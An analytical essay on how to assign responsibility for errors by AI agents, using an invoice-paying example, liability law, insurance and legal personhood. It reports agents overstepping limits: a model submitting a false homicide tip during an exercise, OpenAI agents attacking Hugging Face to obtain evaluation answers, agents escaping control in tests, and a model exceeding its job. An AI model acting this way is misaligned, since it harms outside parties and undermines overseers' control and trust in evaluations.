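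The business professor Ethan Mollick thinks Fable 5.2's unevenness no longer consists of simple errors. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 works, in which he found no major mistakes. But the first version was joyless, and some of its confident readings of poems didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Each problem took minutes to fix, but the model hadn't noticed any of them itself. This makes it seriously difficult to assign blame, because a user can't stay within a limit that nobody has pointed out.

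### How people judge the next task

In 2023, Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, then the leading model, consultants who used it finished 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those who didn't. On a further task, chosen because GPT-4 was poor at it, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers called the uneven boundary of its abilities a "jagged frontier". GPT-4 is long out of date, but users still have to work out which tasks newer models do poorly.

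In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 judgements, across 79 kinds of task, of how seeing a right or wrong answer to one question changes what people expect on another. These expectations followed consistent patterns, but the models' abilities didn't match them. When the stakes were high, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had made people too confident.

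In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux found a likely reason: people judge AI by what is hard for humans. They treat a success on a hard problem, or a failure on an easy one, as strong evidence about everything else the system does. That works fairly well with people, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add up a bill.

A member of the public who assumes that an agent good at one task will be good at another has made an understandable mistake and deserves little blame. A company that runs the agent on thousands of tasks has less excuse, because it can count the errors. A developer that advertises its model's results in mathematics has the least excuse, because it can expect customers to conclude that the model handles easier sums.

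### Which figure counts

Suppose a building supplier has an agent pay its 1,000 invoices a month, 900 domestic and 100 foreign. The agent pays 99.9% of the domestic invoices correctly and 91% of the foreign ones, so on average it makes 0.9 errors a month on domestic invoices and 9 on foreign ones. Its overall reliability is about 99%, but the foreign invoices, a tenth of the work, produce about nine tenths of the errors.

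Whether the 99% or the 91% matters for blame depends on which decision people are criticising. The firm's decision to buy the agent affected all 1,000 invoices. If a clerk would have got 2% of them wrong, the agent halves the errors, so buying it was sensible. The decision to let it pay foreign invoices unchecked affected only 100. Giving those back to the clerk would have cut the total from 9.9 errors to 2.9, so the 91% counts against that decision, and a foreign manufacturer still waiting for its money can fairly disregard the 99%.

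But the agent's measured reliability depends on how the invoices are grouped. Suppose that 20 of the foreign invoices deduct a credit note, which is a refund on an earlier order, and the agent gets 8 of those wrong but only 1 of the other 80. It is then 60% reliable on credit notes and nearly 99% reliable on ordinary foreign invoices, so a firm would not be foolish to let it pay the ordinary ones. If the invoices were divided until each was its own group, the agent's reliability on each would be either 0% or 100%, and delegating any invoice it got wrong would look like an obvious mistake. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and arithmetic alone can't determine which group to use.

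Firms that test AI also have to choose groups of tasks. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate because they wanted to focus on the fields where the most advanced AI will matter most. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its factual test, most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed.

A group of tasks should count separately for blame only if people could have recognised it before handing over the task, since they can't act on a difference they can't see. A bookkeeper, for example, can recognise a credit note. The group also needs enough cases to measure. Eight errors in 20 cases is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 19% to 64%, a wide range but all of it far above 0.1%. And someone has to define the groups before anything goes wrong, because afterwards the victim's lawyer will choose the smallest group that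 contains the accident and the seller's lawyer will choose the largest.

### Competence and conduct

Even a perfect set of groups would measure only competence (how well a system does its task), not conduct (what it does to other people along the way and whether it stays within what its users have allowed).

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was following Anthropic's instructions to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the model submitted a false tip by filling in a form to indicate that it might have information about one of the killings. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its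 unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

A test of form-filling might have counted this as a success, because the model found, completed and sent the form. The harm was that detectives could have spent time on an invented lead in a case with a grieving family. Anthropic built the model, ran it and set the exercise, so it was developer, deployer and user at once, and it is to blame under both the control view and the ownership view. Haiku's record at web tasks does not excuse Anthropic. If an invented submission would do harm on 1 web page in 5,000, a model that acts on 50,000 random pages will reach about ten such pages.

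The other case concerns far more capable agents. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were trying to get the test answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. He wants the court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

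The suit also claims that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning that they interfere with rights a whole community shares. None of these claims depends on how well the models do their tasks, and the agents' skill made the attack worse. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a fair point about who else should face scrutiny, but in making it OpenAI also concedes that the problem was known.

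According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when its agents escaped its control in tests, but told the public about only 27. Neither number comes with a count of the test runs, so we can't calculate an error rate from them. Eighty incidents would be alarming in a thousand runs but might be a sign of careful record-keeping in ten million. The count still bears on the knowledge condition for blame, because a company that has recorded 80 such incidents can't say that the next one was unforeseeable.

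Testers can score an agent's conduct as they would any other task. In one test of office software, Artificial Analysis credits an agent only for objectives it completes without breaking the rules. But a test can include only the rules its writers thought of, and few people would have thought to forbid an agent from sending tips to homicide detectives. Conduct also doesn't improve reliably with competence. In the commentary *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often goes beyond the job.

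An AI system's good record at a task should excuse people only for its errors in that task. A surgeon's low death rate is a reason to trust her in the operating theatre, but it doesn't excuse her for reading her patients' diaries.

### An allocation task by task

Responsibility for errors within tasks could depend on the system's documented limits. A user who knowingly takes an agent beyond a documented limit would be responsible for what goes wrong, and a deployer would be responsible for permitting it. The developer would be responsible if it overstated what the agent could do, or if nobody outside the company could have detected the limit.

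In the building firm, the bookkeeper is the user and the firm is the deployer. If the agent's instructions warn against using it for credit notes, and the bookkeeper has read them but gives it one anyway, she is to blame for the error, as a lawyer is for filing citations unchecked. The firm is also to blame if its payment system could have sent credit notes to a person but didn't, and more so if the firm gave her no time to do them by hand. If the developer promised that the agent handled "all supplier invoices", most of the blame moves to the developer.

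The remaining errors are those the agent makes inside its limits, 0.9 a month on domestic invoices. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from outsiders who may not know that someone is using one. That distinction fits these errors. If the firm overpays a supplier and can't get the money back, it should bear the loss, since it accepted a published error rate in return for cheaper bookkeeping. If the agent harms somebody outside the firm, the firm should pay, because that person never accepted the error rate.

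A developer could easily try to escape blame under this allocation by warning that the agent may make mistakes on any task and that users must check everything. Such a warning doesn't tell users which tasks the agent does poorly. A warning should count only if users can act on it and the company's advertising doesn't contradict it. Under the RISE Act, a developer that tests less has less to disclose. This allocation instead gives developers a reason to test more, because they are responsible for any limits they leave others to discover.

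The documents also have to stay unchanged long enough for people to rely on them. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's hallucination rate in the announcement from 4.2% to 2% within three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The figure for an older model fell at the same time, from 12.2% to 9.4%, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it measured both. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate. That may be true, but a customer who signed a contract before the change would need a dated copy of the page to show the earlier figure.

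Making a developer pay for a limit that it carefully looked for and missed amounts to strict liability, so it needs a legal basis. Herbosch suggests one for American law, arguing that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. In the usual example, a bottle leaves the factory with a crack, and the maker is liable however careful it was. If the agent fails on credit notes because its training data contained hardly any, the developer would be liable on the same basis. The analogy isn't exact, since a cracked bottle differs from the others in the batch, while every copy of the agent has the same gap. But a customer can't see a gap in the training data any more than a crack inside the glass.

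Under a negligence standard, many of these victims would get no compensation. In Hawthorne, a lawyer asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate at all if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents pose to outsiders.

### Updates

Suppose the developer releases a new version of the invoice agent. It makes no errors on ordinary foreign invoices and gets 5 credit notes wrong instead of 8, but its reliability on domestic invoices falls from 99.9% to 99.7%. It now makes 7.7 errors a month instead of 9.9, and the developer can truthfully advertise an improvement. But the firm has been checking only foreign invoices, so the errors that nobody catches have tripled, from 0.9 a month to 2.7.

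The firm would probably not notice for some time. Three errors in a month look bad, but the old version would also have made three or more in about one month in sixteen. Real updates can also make a model better overall but worse at one task. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol, the overall score rose by 2 points, but the score on one test of software questions fell by 14 because the new model was more likely to leave out key facts.

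A user who relied on the old version's limits had good reason to, much like a driver in Britain who hasn't heard that the government has suspended his car's authorisation. The developer should therefore be responsible for errors in any task where the new version does worse, until it has told its customers which tasks those are. If the developer also keeps the old version available, a deployer that switches without testing shares responsibility.

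### Hidden limits

Credit notes are easy to spot. But if errors depended on some combination of layout, wording and length that no bookkeeper could recognise, the 60% figure would be useless to her even if the developer published it.

This makes the guessing rate more important for blame than its 5% weight suggests. A model that usually admits when it doesn't know tells the user about the limit when she needs to know, so if she overrides it, she knowingly goes past that limit. A model that guesses gives her no such warning, so its developer should answer for its hidden limits. Assigning blame this way would give developers a financial reason to train models to admit ignorance, which the rankings hardly provide.

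An agent that stopped to ask about every second invoice would move responsibility back to the bookkeeper, who would soon approve its requests without reading them. Its questions should count as warnings only if they are rare and clear enough for a busy person to consider.

### Chains of agents

Businesses increasingly connect agents to each other. One company's agent might read an invoice, another's convert the currency and a third's make the payment. If each agent is 99% reliable at its own step and the errors are independent, the chain is right about 97% of the time, and a chain of ten about 90%. The customer could therefore have a poor system even if every company in the chain had a verified record.

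Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that each party in such a chain is responsible for what it accepts from the one before, because it could have refused. Under this rule, an agent that acts on a language model's bad advice is responsible for acting on it, the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the person who chose to use the whole chain has final responsibility for that choice.

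This works well for outsiders, who can turn to the owner of the agent that harmed them without first working out which of ten programs went wrong. It is less convincing as a way of dividing the loss afterwards, because the freedom to refuse an answer is little help to someone who can't tell that it is wrong. A family doctor's practice could also refuse an eye test's result, but nobody there can read the photograph to check it. Burgess adds that users take on much of the risk when they agree to terms and conditions, but admits that people often do so without much thought.

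The task-by-task allocation can apply at each link instead. If the currency agent's maker documents it for euros only and the payment company sends it yen, the payment company bears the loss as a user who exceeded a documented limit. If the maker documented it for all currencies, the maker bears the loss. Each company must keep a record of what it received and sent, or the last one in the chain will bear the loss, as the Post Office's operators did.

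### Relative fault

Colorado adopted a rule for AI in 2026 under which developers and deployers each pay damages in proportion to their fault. Tesla similarly owed 33% of the damages in a Florida case.

Suppose the invoice agent confuses two suppliers and reports a solvent one to a credit agency, and the supplier loses a $20,000 contract as a result. Under relative fault, a court might assign 50% of the blame to the developer for overstating the agent's abilities, 40% to the firm and 10% to the bookkeeper. The developer would owe $10,000, the firm $8,000 and the bookkeeper $2,000. If the developer has gone out of business, the supplier loses half her compensation, whereas under joint and several liability she could collect all of it from the firm.

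Relative fault works when users ignore warnings, deployers let them, or developers exaggerate what the agent can do. It doesn't work for limits that nobody could detect. A developer that tested thoroughly isn't at fault, so the whole $20,000 falls on whoever made some small mistake. Nguyen and colleagues' study of mock jurors suggests that this would often be the user. A legislature that wanted the task-by-task allocation would have to combine relative fault with a rule that makes the developer liable for undetectable limits even if it was careful.

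### Insurance and certificates

Insurers have a direct interest in how reliable an agent is at each task. If the average payment error costs $300, insuring the invoice agent for everything costs about $2,970 a month before the insurer's expenses, while insuring it for domestic invoices alone costs $270. A firm that saw both prices would probably go back to paying foreign invoices by hand, even if it had never read the agent's documentation.

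Some of this market exists. In 2025 the company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for claims over AI products that perform worse than they did at first. It gave the Financial Times the example of a chatbot that starts out right 95% of the time and drops to 85%. An American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has agents tested against its own standard and offers insurance for those that pass. Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. Since January 2026, the standard business liability wording that many American insurers use has included optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

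Insurers' caution is reasonable, because insurance depends on losses not all happening at once. If 10,000 firms use the same model, an update that triples its errors triples claims across all of them at the same time. An insurer can limit its exposure to one model, as it limits the number of houses it covers on one flood plain, but then a popular model may be hard to insure.

A certificate could help insurers and courts if it named the tasks it covered, as Britain's authorisations name the places and circumstances in which a car may drive itself. A tester needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without an error to show, at 95% confidence, that an agent errs no more than once in 1,000 on one kind of task. Testing ten kinds of task would take 30,000, and someone has to know the right answer to each. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of November,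 so a certificate could be out of date within three months. Certification would be practical for a few common tasks where errors are costly, such as payments. For a general-purpose agent's other tasks, people will be relying on demonstrated reliability at best.

### Holding the agent itself answerable

If responsibility is hard to divide among people, the law could place it on the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could be sued without having a vote or being thought conscious. The paper's main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, so there may be no person left to sue when it harms someone.

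Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind several companies, so a claimant can sue the ship itself. A court can have the ship seized and, if the owners don't settle the claim, sold to pay the debt. The paper suggests that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

The comparison between agents and ships works only as far as the agent has something worth taking. A ship is valuable and can't be in two ports at once, whereas an agent may have $400 in its account, and seizing one copy of its software doesn't affect the others. To make claims against agents worth bringing, a legislature would have to require each agent to have insurance or a deposit from the start, which in practice a human or a company would have to pay for.

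If an agent has an owner, suing the agent would mostly help the owner. Air Canada tried to shift responsibility for its chatbot's promises onto the chatbot, and a firm could do the same with an agent it had deliberately left without funds. Legal personhood therefore makes most sense as a last resort for agents whose owners nobody can find. Even then it provides only compensation, since Sparrow's doubt about whether punishing a machine means anything applies as much to an invoice agent as to an aircraft.

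Burgess imagines the law treating AI agents first as objects, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals. This resembles the competence view, with the agent as the learner driver. But a child doesn't become responsible by getting more sums right. We hold adults responsible because they can understand a complaint, answer it and change what they do. A record of paying 99.9% of invoices correctly is not evidence that an agent can do these things.
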